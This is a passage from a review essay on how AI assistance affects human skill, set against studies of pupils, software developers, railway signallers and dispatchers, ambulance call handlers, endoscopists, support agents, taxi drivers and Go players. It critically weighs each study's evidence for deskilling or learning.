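
The tutor version, which Bastani and colleagues present as the remedy, was designed for teaching and largely removed the harm. But although its pupils more than doubled their practice results, they did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone. In the terms of Huang and Vishnoi's model, pupils learned about as much from a case worked through with the tutor as from one worked through alone.

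According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, including the high achievers. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of other studies, finds that general-purpose chatbots can impair memory and critical thinking when pupils use them without guidance. Microsoft sells such tools, so its report of their harms is more credible.

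GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would make fewer mistakes. That probably doesn't weaken the finding, because pupils copied the answers instead of working them out, and better answers are even more tempting to copy.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, as they completed tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The difference was statistically significant and fairly large, about three quarters of a standard deviation. Users of the assistant weren't significantly faster, since some spent a good part of their time writing questions to it.

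The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why a program doesn't work. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them by themselves. They seem to have learned much of what they did from these errors, which people usually want an assistant to prevent. Weaker debugging skills among developers who use AI are a problem if we hope that people will supervise AI, because supervisors need to spot what is wrong with a program.

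Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways developers used the assistant. Developers learned little if they delegated the whole task, started on their own but handed over more and more of the work, or kept asking the AI to fix their errors. They learned about as much as those without AI if they asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, asked for an explanation along with the code, or had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code.

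The developers chose their own way of working, so these patterns are weak grounds for advice. Someone who asks conceptual questions may be more curious or know more to start with, and might have done well in the quiz anyway. Each pattern also describes only a few people. To find out whether the way of working makes the difference, researchers would have to assign it, as Gajos and Mamykina did with explanations.

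### What the teaching conditions had in common

People mostly learned when the aid left them something to work out. Those who read an explanation without a recommendation had to reach the conclusion themselves, and pupils who were given hints still had to finish the problem. When the aid gave a complete answer, people usually accepted it and learned little. This fits what Manzey and colleagues found.

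But an aid that leaves room for thought doesn't always make people think. All users of the functional plant display had the same graphics, yet some learned only superficially. People can also learn when the AI gives them the answer, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero and as the developers did when they had the AI write their code and then asked about it. These people wanted to understand the answer, and for the grandmasters that was the purpose of the exercise. So the amount of help matters less than whether the person still has a reason to ask why.

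Time spent on the problem is a competing explanation. Working out an answer usually takes longer than accepting one, and people who spend longer on a problem may remember more of it whatever the aid looks like. The distinction makes little practical difference to a dispatcher, who is short of time either way.

Most of these studies also tested people within hours or days. The exception, the six-month plant study, found the widest spread of outcomes. Small differences in how people use an aid have more time to add up over months, so the average result of a short experiment may be a poor guide to any one dispatcher's long-term outcome.

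### Learning from a railway's results

The pupils, the developers and the participants in the nutrition experiments all worked on questions with a right answer. A dispatcher gets weaker evidence. Suppose she ignores the assistant's advice and sends the long freight train first. The yard switch works four times out of five, so she will usually save 26 minutes and conclude that the advice was too cautious. If the situation comes up once a month, the chance that the switch never sticks in five months is

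$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

After ten months it is still about 11%. Until the switch sticks, every result teaches her the wrong lesson.

Delayed feedback makes this worse. If a dispatcher holds a freight train at 7:40 and its crew runs out of hours at noon in someone else's territory, she may never hear of it. By the time a monthly report shows the missed connections, she has made thousands of other decisions. The developers who learned from their errors saw an error message within seconds and knew which line had caused it.

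Explanations might therefore help dispatchers more than pupils. A dispatcher who is told "this switch sticks one time in five" learns immediately what she would need a year or more to learn from results. But noisy feedback makes a false explanation hard to detect. If the railway repairs the switch and nobody updates the assistant, it will keep recommending that she hold long trains. Each time she does, the commuter train will arrive on time, so the advice will seem right.

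In the nutrition experiments, people learned most when they got an explanation without a recommendation. Learning this way takes time to think, which a dispatcher seldom has between calls. A grid operator with five minutes to choose a remedy will want the recommendation, and she should probably have it. Like the grandmasters, who didn't learn during a tournament game, a train dispatcher may learn most from a blocked track once the trains are moving again, if her shift leaves her ten quiet minutes to ask why the assistant held the freight train.

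## Studies of dispatchers in simulators and control rooms

Most participants in the experiments on forgetting and learning had never worked as professional dispatchers or controllers. Other researchers have studied professionals on railways, in air traffic control, at airlines and in an ambulance dispatch centre. They mostly measured how well people and software performed together, how hard the work felt, or how much people trusted the software. In a British railway simulation and a Danish trial, researchers also recorded how well dispatchers worked without the aid, but they did not report whether this changed over time.

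### British signallers and automatic route setting

Signallers, who control train traffic on the British railway, have worked for decades on parts of the network with Automatic Route Setting (ARS). ARS uses the timetable to set each train's route and fixed algorithms to decide which of two late trains goes first. It is older rule-based automation, not AI that learns from data, but it chooses actions and carries them out. In normal running it can handle every timetabled train while the signaller watches. A signaller who disagrees with ARS can block it from a piece of track or set a route before it does. If lack of practice erodes dispatching skill, signallers who have used ARS for years should be among the first to show the decline.

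Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), tested six signallers on a training simulator. All had worked at the same large London signal box for at least five years and knew the simulated area from their daily work. Each did three half-hour runs, in varying order. In one, they set every route by hand. In another, they could use auto-routes, which send every train that reaches a given point along the same preset path. In the third, they had automatic route setting (ARS). Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The simulator scored each run against the timetable, and the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

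| | By hand | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the platform closed | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload afterwards | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Researchers rarely see long-term users of an assistant work without it, which makes the 75% score valuable. But the ten-point gap between working by hand and working with ARS shows how much ARS helped that day, not how much skill the signallers had lost. A signaller who had never used ARS might also score 75% by hand, because someone who has to set every route herself will sometimes be late with one. The researchers had neither the signallers' scores from before they used ARS nor scores from signallers who still work by hand. Working by hand is still common in Britain, but those signallers would have to be tested on their own territory, and no two territories are equally hard, so the scores would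 be difficult to compare.

Each score also covers a whole run, half of which was ordinary traffic, so it is unclear how well these signallers handled the platform closure by hand. A loss of skill would matter most there, because getting trains around a closed platform takes judgement, while setting routes in ordinary traffic mostly takes speed and attention.

The workload ratings fit Bainbridge's account of taking over from automation. With ARS on, the signallers had only watched for about six minutes in every fifteen, compared with about 20 seconds when they worked by hand. When the platform closed, their workload more than doubled. They had to place electronic reminders to stop ARS from sending trains into the platform, and Balfe and colleagues think they also had to take in more information to catch up with the traffic. The work still felt easier with ARS than by hand, so the problem was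 mild.

### Who intervenes and who understands

In a second study, *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers in their own control rooms, at eight workstations in four centres. All had at least five years' experience with ARS. For 90 minutes in the late afternoon, an observer noted every five seconds what each signaller was doing, and then asked them to agree or disagree with 19 statements about ARS.

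On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time just watching, 9% intervening, and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. The time individual signallers spent intervening ranged from 1% (about one minute) to 19% (about 17 minutes), and it varied even between those who had almost identical traffic at the same workstation.

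Signallers who intervened little were more likely to say that they trusted ARS and understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups didn't differ in their views of its competence. All the signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performs well in disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves. In laboratory studies, trust had depended mainly on a system's reliability and competence, so Balfe and colleagues propose that understanding may matter more in real control rooms.

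The evidence for this is only suggestive. The groups were compared on 19 statements for each of three activities (watching, intervening and being off-task), and about three of these 57 comparisons would be statistically significant by chance. Nine were, so there is probably a real pattern, but the result for any single statement is unreliable with groups of five to eight people. One signaller worked at the same workstation on two trouble-free days and intervened far more on one than on the other, so 90 minutes is a weak basis for sorting people into those who intervene and those who don't.

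The signallers also rated their own understanding of ARS. The researchers could have checked these ratings by asking the signallers to predict which route ARS would set next, since ARS doesn't show this.

Signallers make and carry out their own decisions when they intervene. If the pattern is real, those who feel they understand ARS best do this least, so a better mental model of ARS could come with less practice at running the railway, and weaker skills. Less practice need not follow, because a signaller can work out a plan, see that ARS is about to carry it out, and leave it alone. The observer saw signallers intervene right after sitting back, so they must have been taking something in. But an observer can't tell a signaller who silently agrees with ARS from one who isn't thinking about the trains.

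### Automatic trains in a Dutch simulator

The Dutch study in the human factors report from Europe's Rail examined a change to the trains, not advice to dispatchers. It tested a form of automatic train operation in which software drives the train between stations and a driver supervises. The study ran for seven days at a simulation centre in Utrecht, with thirteen traffic controllers (who set routes and deal with drivers), six network controllers (who replan and cancel trains) and seven drivers. In the morning they worked through a set of delays and then a larger disruption with today's trains. In the afternoon they repeated both with every train on automatic operation.

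In the delay scenario, the traffic controllers' average workload rose from 2.8 in the morning to 3.6 in the afternoon on a seven-point scale, and the network controllers' rose from 2.2 to 3.3. Workload did not differ significantly in the disruption scenario. Among all the participants, including the drivers, average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day. The controllers said the afternoon's scenarios were easier because they already knew them from the morning, so the simulation may well understate the extra work. However, most of them didn't know the area, and faults in the simulator may have added to their workload.

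Much of the extra work came from a change in who handles small delays. Today a Dutch traffic controller deals with a late train locally by changing the time at which its route will be set. An automatic train follows the planned times, so the network controller has to change the plan itself. The traffic control software in the simulation could not detect conflicts or suggest solutions. On Bainbridge's argument, handling small delays is practice that keeps people ready for large ones. Here that practice moved from traffic controllers to network controllers, and no software took over the decision. Researchers who tested only traffic controllers could mistake this shift for deskilling by an assistant.

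The participants also expected drivers to call traffic controllers less often. Drivers now sometimes call when they think they can make up a delay, or to find out what is going on. If software makes up the delay, drivers have less reason to call, and controllers lose one of the reminders that keep them thinking about the traffic.

In one debriefing, controllers described mistakes they find in the official plan. A train might have permission to run at 100 km/h when its rolling stock can only do 80, and some bridges take longer to open on one day than on another. The controllers wondered how automatic operation would handle that. They learned these facts, like the one about the sticking yard switch, by dealing with the consequences.

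Europe's Rail reports on "mental model development", which it assessed by asking participants whether they had got used to the area and its timetable. Between the two afternoon sessions, the traffic controllers' average answer rose from 4.0 to 4.3 out of 5, and the network controllers' stayed at 3.3. These answers measure how familiar the area felt to participants, not what they could predict about it. The researchers had also planned to measure performance, but they left the data out because technical problems interrupted some runs, so the study has no measure of skill with or without automatic trains.

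### AI assistants reach the railways

The German infrastructure manager DB InfraGO is rolling out an AI assistance tool for its dispatchers, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artificial intelligence to support train dispatchers*. The company wants a fully digital decision-making workflow by 2027 to regulate trains better on busy routes.

Other tools are still at the demonstration stage. In May 2026, developers met in Borlänge, Sweden, to show tools that detect conflicts between trains and propose or carry out a solution. Some have a conversational interface built on large language models. Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026) describes these tools as significantly reducing dispatchers' workload, but it gives no results from dispatchers who used them. Users did evaluate another assistant, described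 in *Cooperation between a human traffic manager and an AI assistant*, but its developers call the results preliminary and the experiments limited in scale.

During a rollout like DB InfraGO's, a railway can still test people who have never worked with AI advice. Once everyone has had the tool for a few years, the railway can no longer collect these baseline scores, as is now the case for the British signallers.

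### Grid operators and a changing grid

Researchers at the French grid operator RTE took the risk of deskilling seriously before RTE's operators had an AI assistant. When the researchers wrote *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* in 2020, the operators had few tools that made recommendations and relied mainly on experience to know which remedies for an overloaded line were worth trying in a simulation.

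The RTE researchers name over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging risks for control rooms. Their operators have deep knowledge of the equipment in their own area and how electricity behaves there. Persuasive recommendations could lead them to rely on the system and gradually lose this knowledge, with "potentially catastrophic consequences when it fails". The researchers want operators to train regularly and solve some problems by hand. They define an assistant as something that should make work more efficient "while still developing operator skills". These are design aims, and nobody had measured whether operators who used such an assistant would keep or lose their skills.

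The paper also contains a good argument for assistance. Wind and solar power make flows more variable, and the grid's behaviour now shifts even within a year, so remedies that used to work may fail. An operator's experience can go out of date even if she practises every day, and learning a different part of the grid can take her months of manual study. RTE hopes to use at least twice as many of the grid's possible adjustments as before, more often and in more varied ways, and an assistant would presumably propose some that no operator had thought of. She could learn from these, especially if she reran them in the simulator and changed one thing at a time.

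A changing grid also makes any loss of skill harder to measure, because an operator who does worse without the assistant than she did two years earlier may be facing a more difficult grid. A comparison group would have to take the test on the same grid in the same year. The control room that already uses GridOptions would be an obvious place to try this comparison.

### Air traffic controllers and flight dispatchers

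Aids for air traffic controllers often start with conflict detection, warning that two aircraft will come too close. In a 2005 study, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers such an aid. As Balfe and colleagues summarise it, the aid improved performance only when it caught every conflict. The controllers were working with an aid that makes mistakes, so this result may not reflect their skill without it. A controller who misses a conflict because the aid didn't flag it may be as good as ever at finding conflicts when she knows she has to find them herself.

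It is also unclear whether aids that propose solutions should match the controller's own style. Suppose a controller usually turns the slower of two aircraft behind the faster one. She can quickly check a proposal to do the same, and is likely to accept it. But she learns nothing from it because she would have done it anyway, and if her habit is a poor one, the proposal reinforces it. A proposal to change one aircraft's altitude might show her something new, provided she has time to think about it and doesn't reject it as odd. An aid designed for acceptance may therefore do little to improve controllers' skills, and acceptance rates wouldn't show this.

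In experiments as early as the 1990s, flight dispatchers worked with software that suggested new routes for aircraft already in flight. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) starts from the fact that designers cannot foresee every situation, so such software will sometimes fail badly in one they missed. The usual "safety valve" is to keep a person involved who is supposed to apply her own expertise.

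Having a dispatcher review the software's suggestions only adds much safety if she judges them independently. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, which repeated one with 30 pilots. It examined when computer suggestions change a dispatcher's planning, for better or worse, and how they affect her thinking. For example, the software might send a flight south of a storm because its forecast leaves out a second storm developing there. A dispatcher who starts from the map would compare both sides. One who starts from the suggestion may only check that the aircraft has enough fuel for the southern route, which wouldn't add much safety. Endsley later made a similar point about AI recommendations. An experiment of this kind can show how a suggestion influences a dispatcher's plan, but not how years of suggestions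 affect her ability to plan without them.

### An AI alert for cardiac arrest

The most rigorous study of dispatchers with an AI aid was done in ambulance dispatch. When someone's heart stops, the call handler has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what a frightened caller says, then talk the caller through chest compressions. Call handlers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests in the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

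Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a machine learning model that analyzed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of the likelihood of cardiac arrest every second. For 16 months from September 2018, whenever the estimate passed a threshold, a computer randomly selected whether to show the call handler an alert. All the call handlers, who were nurses and paramedics, took part. The analysis covers 654 calls in which the patients actually were in cardiac arrest.

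| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Call handler recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| From the alert, shown or hidden, to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The alert made no significant difference. The gap was 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so a modest benefit remains possible. The model had found all of these arrests, on average about 20 seconds before the call handlers did, but the call handlers still missed 22 of them with the alert on their screens.

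One likely reason is that about 82% of the alerts shown were for patients who turned out not to have had a cardiac arrest. A call handler who learns from experience that four alerts in five are wrong has a fairly accurate mental model of how often the assistant errs, but may still be wrong to ignore the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that acting on every alert would have caught 54 more arrests and required 1,519 additional emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. That would have raised the total number of such responses by 2.7%, which many people would consider worthwhile for a life-threatening condition. No call handler could work this out from her own calls, because the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day, roughly one of them correct.

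The alerts were also poor teaching material. As *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, the tool did not explain how it reached its predictions. A message such as "the caller has twice described gasping" would have shown the call handler what to listen for next time. People in the nutrition experiments learned from explanations given without an answer, but the Copenhagen call handlers received only the tool's prediction.

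The trial's design comes close to a return-to-manual test, although its purpose wasn't to measure learning. In the calls with hidden alerts, call handlers who had been seeing alerts for weeks or months worked without one, and they couldn't tell which kind of call they were in. Recognition in those calls should have dropped over the months if the alerts had made call handlers worse at listening, and risen if they had learned something from the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues report only the total for the whole period. Splitting the 336 calls into an early and a late half would allow a rough check, but random variation alone could shift the difference between the halves by about six percentage points either way, so only a large change would be detectable.

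The main comparison, between shown and hidden alerts, can't detect learning because the trial randomised calls, not people. If the alerts had taught every call handler to recognise cardiac arrest better, the handlers would have used this skill in both kinds of call, so both figures would have risen and the difference between them would have stayed small. Deskilling would have lowered both figures in the same way. To measure either effect, the trial would have needed a group of call handlers who never saw an alert.

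### Where dispatchers' knowledge comes from

Unlike the trials, interviews and fieldwork cover how dispatchers come to know a network they mostly see on screens. Jessica Lindblom and a colleague at Uppsala University studied all eight of Sweden's train traffic control centres over two and a half years. During routine work and accidents, they observed traffic controllers and the information officers who tell passengers about delays and platform changes.

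The researchers call this *remote situatedness*, a practical knowledge of distant places and a sense of connection to them. Controllers know the track as if they were standing beside it, which helps them predict problems there. Part of this knowledge is shared. A controller and an information officer often work out together what a piece of information means, and their connection to a place depends on colleagues as well as technology. The researchers also describe cases in which the connection broke down and railway operations suffered.

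This research did not involve an AI assistant, but it suggests a loss that testing dispatchers individually would miss. Suppose an assistant sends platform changes straight to the passenger information system. The controller no longer has to explain the change to the information officer, who might have replied that a school group was waiting on the old platform. Each could still do as well as before on an individual test, even though together they know less about the station. The fieldwork lasted two and a half years, but it examined how the work is done, not how any one controller's knowledge changed over that time.

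In their Swiss interviews, Zinsli and colleagues looked more closely at where dispatchers use knowledge in their work. Their mapping method, WIL-FRAM, separates the information a person needs at a given moment from the knowledge needed to use it. For example, to estimate when a late train will reach a junction, a dispatcher needs the information that it has just left a station and the knowledge of how much time trains lose on that stretch in icy weather. The distinction is useful for judging an assistant because a forecast replaces both, yet dispatchers build up their knowledge by making such estimates and seeing how they turn out.

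In the five interviews about a dispatching scenario, experts tried to understand the situation before looking for a solution. They also kept an up-to-date picture of the whole system, including its people and equipment. Zinsli and colleagues conclude that AI should help experts make sense of a situation and challenge their decisions with counterarguments, instead of giving them advice. It should help novices, who rely more on formal procedures, find the relevant procedure and learn from past cases.

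The interviews support the description of experts and novices better than they support the advice. Nobody tested whether experts learn from counterarguments or just find them annoying. The advice about novices could even backfire, since a newcomer who always gets the right procedure from the software may not learn to find it herself, which is the upskilling inhibition the tool is meant to prevent. Five interviews are too few to choose between such designs, though they are enough to suggest them.

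For *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control*, Balfe, Wilson and colleagues (2011) interviewed ten ARS users in depth about their attitudes to the system. Much of what the users said concerned whether they could understand ARS and predict what it would do, and often they couldn't. ARS had reduced physical work but may have increased mental work, because signallers had to anticipate its actions in order to control it. It didn't reduce their workload during disruption.

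This extra mental work may be good for signallers' skill. To guess whether ARS will send the freight train first, a signaller has to know where both trains are, when each will reach the junction, and how ARS ranks them. She would need to know the first two to make the decision herself. An assistant that announced its plans clearly would be more pleasant to use, but she could read them without working anything out. This is only an inference from what ten people said about their work, and none of them took a test.

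### Years of use and the two mental models

Several of these studies involve people with years of experience, but they spent little time with each person.

| Study | People | Aid | Period of study | Work without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balfe and colleagues, simulator | 6 signallers | Rule-based route setting | Three half-hour runs each | Scored once |
| Balfe and colleagues, control rooms | 21 signallers | Rule-based route setting | 90 minutes each, three of them twice | Not tested |
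| Europe's Rail | 19 controllers | Automatic trains, no advice | One day each | Workload rated, performance not analysed |
| Blomberg and colleagues | Copenhagen's call handlers | AI alert | 16 months of calls | Measured in calls with hidden alerts, not broken down by month |
| Zinsli and colleagues | Five interviews | None | Two hours each | Not tested |

These studies cover dispatchers' mental models of the assistant more than their models of the network. The ARS users offer the best evidence, because all 21 had used the system for at least five years. They mostly said they understood what it does. They were less sure why it makes the decisions it does, and they differed widely in whether they could predict it. Evidently, five years of daily use doesn't guarantee a good mental model of an assistant, even one with fixed rules. Forming a good model is probably harder still when the assistant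 is an AI system that its supplier retrains every few months.

The evidence on the network model is weaker. The Swedish and Swiss studies describe what dispatchers know about their railway, and the manual runs show that signallers can still operate their railway by hand. None of this shows what an assistant added to that knowledge or took away from it. After ten years of watching ARS, a signaller may have noticed solutions she would never have tried, or she may have stopped noticing which trains run late, and a score of 75% would be compatible with either.

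Researchers could still get some of the missing evidence from British signalling without waiting another ten years. Some signallers presumably learned the job by hand and moved to ARS later, while others have had ARS since they were trainees. Researchers could have both groups signal by hand on the simulator, with enough disruption to require judgement. If those who started with ARS did clearly worse, that would point to upskilling inhibition, but the comparison would have to allow for the other group probably being older and more experienced. Researchers would also have to run the test before the signallers who learned by hand retire.

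## Work records from other occupations

Hospitals, call centres and taxi companies record their staff's work for months or years. If the records go back to before an AI assistant arrived, or cover times when it was off, researchers can look for changes in unaided performance without putting anyone in a simulator. They also see people doing their real jobs, often unaware that anyone will study their work. But other things change at work during those months, and it can be hard to tell their effects from the assistant's.

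### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who get used to these marks find fewer adenomas without them.

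Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
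|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The biggest problem with blaming the AI is that the doctors' workload changed at almost the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, and the researchers had no data on how long inspections took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The reason for the examination is missing from the records of more than a third of patients.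 Polish centres that never got the AI would have made a good comparison group, because the suspension affected them too.

The results with the AI on also suggest that lost skill doesn't fully explain the fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost 6 points of skill and the AI had added 8, they should have found adenomas in about 30% of aided colonoscopies, but they found them in 25.3%, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerate the AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. But a heavier workload or healthier patients could also explain the result, since either would have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

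Much of the fall came from a few people. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. Some of this could be regression to the mean after a few lucky months.

The speed of the change also suggests that the doctors may have changed where they looked. They seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, since they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the picture less when the AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks may keep waiting when it is off. That would still be deskilling and leave patients worse off, but she might recover quickly once she noticed the habit.

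In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer the milder interpretation that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole surface or deciding what to do about a growth. This is possible, but the Polish records don't show an improvement elsewhere that would make up for the lower detection rate. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

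### Two longer colonoscopy studies

The main follow-up is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The study tracked 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian registry counts colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more.

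| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects a change in who did the colonoscopies, rather than skill transfer. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest starting rates did 299 of the 678 colonoscopies in the first phase but only 56 of the 476 in the last. The rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

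This result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 2. The Norwegian researchers also ignored polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, so the doctors there may have missed mainly small growths that the Norwegian measure leaves out.

Pedersen and colleagues point to the difference in timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may therefore disappear once people work without the aid for a while. A return-to-manual test months after the assistant's removal could miss a decline that would have mattered on the day the assistant failed.

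The Norwegian study provides less evidence about upskilling inhibition. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came well over a year after their first, and once the analysis allowed for differences between them, they hadn't improved. The AI may have stopped them from learning, or they may have already reached a plateau, as Pedersen and colleagues report that trainees elsewhere did after about 300 colonoscopies. The study would have needed a group of similar doctors who never used AI to distinguish between these explanations.

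Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed three years of data, covering 4,712 colonoscopies, from a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at detecting them without it, while those who had been below 25% stayed about the same.

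Three years is long enough for good doctors to improve for other reasons, and again there was no group that never used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial welcoming the result, notes that the team included developers of the software. The editorial wrongly says that detection in the Polish study fell mostly among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were very experienced.

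*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more large adenomas there. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. The hospital had distributed patients equally between rooms but had not randomised them, so this needs confirming. If it is true, the overall detection rate could hold steady while doctors get worse at finding the growths that matter most. A railway that counted only how many conflicts its dispatchers noticed could likewise miss a decline in their ability to notice the most serious ones.

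Medical researchers have discussed deskilling far more than they have measured it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the subject and proposed a research agenda. A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. The direct evidence here comes from three studies of the same visual task. The Polish study reported a decline but has a serious confounder, and the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no decline.

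### Customer-support agents when the AI goes down

The best evidence from work records that people keep what an AI taught them comes from a business software company. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents who help customers by text chat. An AI assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

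Agents with the AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports the same pattern in its summary of an earlier version of the study. Agents with two months' experience and the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. The newcomers may have learned faster, or the software may only have made up for their inexperience.

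Software failures helped to separate these explanations. When the assistant occasionally stopped making suggestions, agents had to answer customers by themselves. They still worked faster than they had before they first used the assistant, which shows that skills had transferred to unassisted work. The advantage was greater for agents who had used the assistant longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

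The result about agents who followed the suggestions closely is surprising, since pupils who took answers from a chatbot learned less. One difference is that a support agent who accepts a reply reads it, sends it, sees how the customer reacts and will probably need a similar reply again soon. The agents also chose how closely to follow the AI, so those who followed it closely may have been keener to improve.

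A more serious objection is that the agents may have learned better wording without becoming better at solving technical problems. They could have finished their chats sooner because they remembered a good opening question or a clear way to explain a password reset. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, makes this more plausible because it found that AI improved the interaction with customers but not how well their problems were resolved. AI also disrupted the work of top performers. The outages are evidence that agents who started with much to learn kept some of what they learned, but they are weak evidence about experts, who had gained little from the assistant.

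The knowledge these agents gained probably wasn't new to the company either. According to *Generative AI in Action*, the evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is consistent with the AI spreading the most capable workers' practices to others. A dispatching assistant trained on past decisions could likewise help a newcomer learn in months what an experienced colleague would have taught her over years. It would be less likely to give that colleague any new understanding.

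### Taxi drivers looking for passengers

Taxi drivers do something closer to dispatching, because they decide where in a network a vehicle should go next. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied an AI that predicts demand and suggests routes where a driver is likely to find a customer. It shortened the time spent cruising without a passenger, but only for low-skilled drivers, which narrowed the productivity gap between them and high-skilled drivers by 14%. For example, if a weaker driver took five minutes longer than a strong one to find a passenger, the AI would save her about 40 seconds.

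These numbers measure how much the AI helped drivers, but not whether they learned from it, because they don't include how the drivers would do with it switched off. AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* reports that many less skilled drivers didn't use the app even though it could have helped them considerably. Those who did may have been more motivated, or may have turned it on when they expected it to be useful, so the benefit to other drivers could be different. Taxi companies may already have the data for a return-to-manual test, in records of searches that drivers made with the app off.

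Emergency dispatchers make a similar decision when they choose where idle ambulances wait for the next call. The taxi result suggests demand forecasts would help newcomers most. It gives no reason to expect newcomers to do well when forecasts are unavailable.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and similar programs soon became available to everyone. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made.

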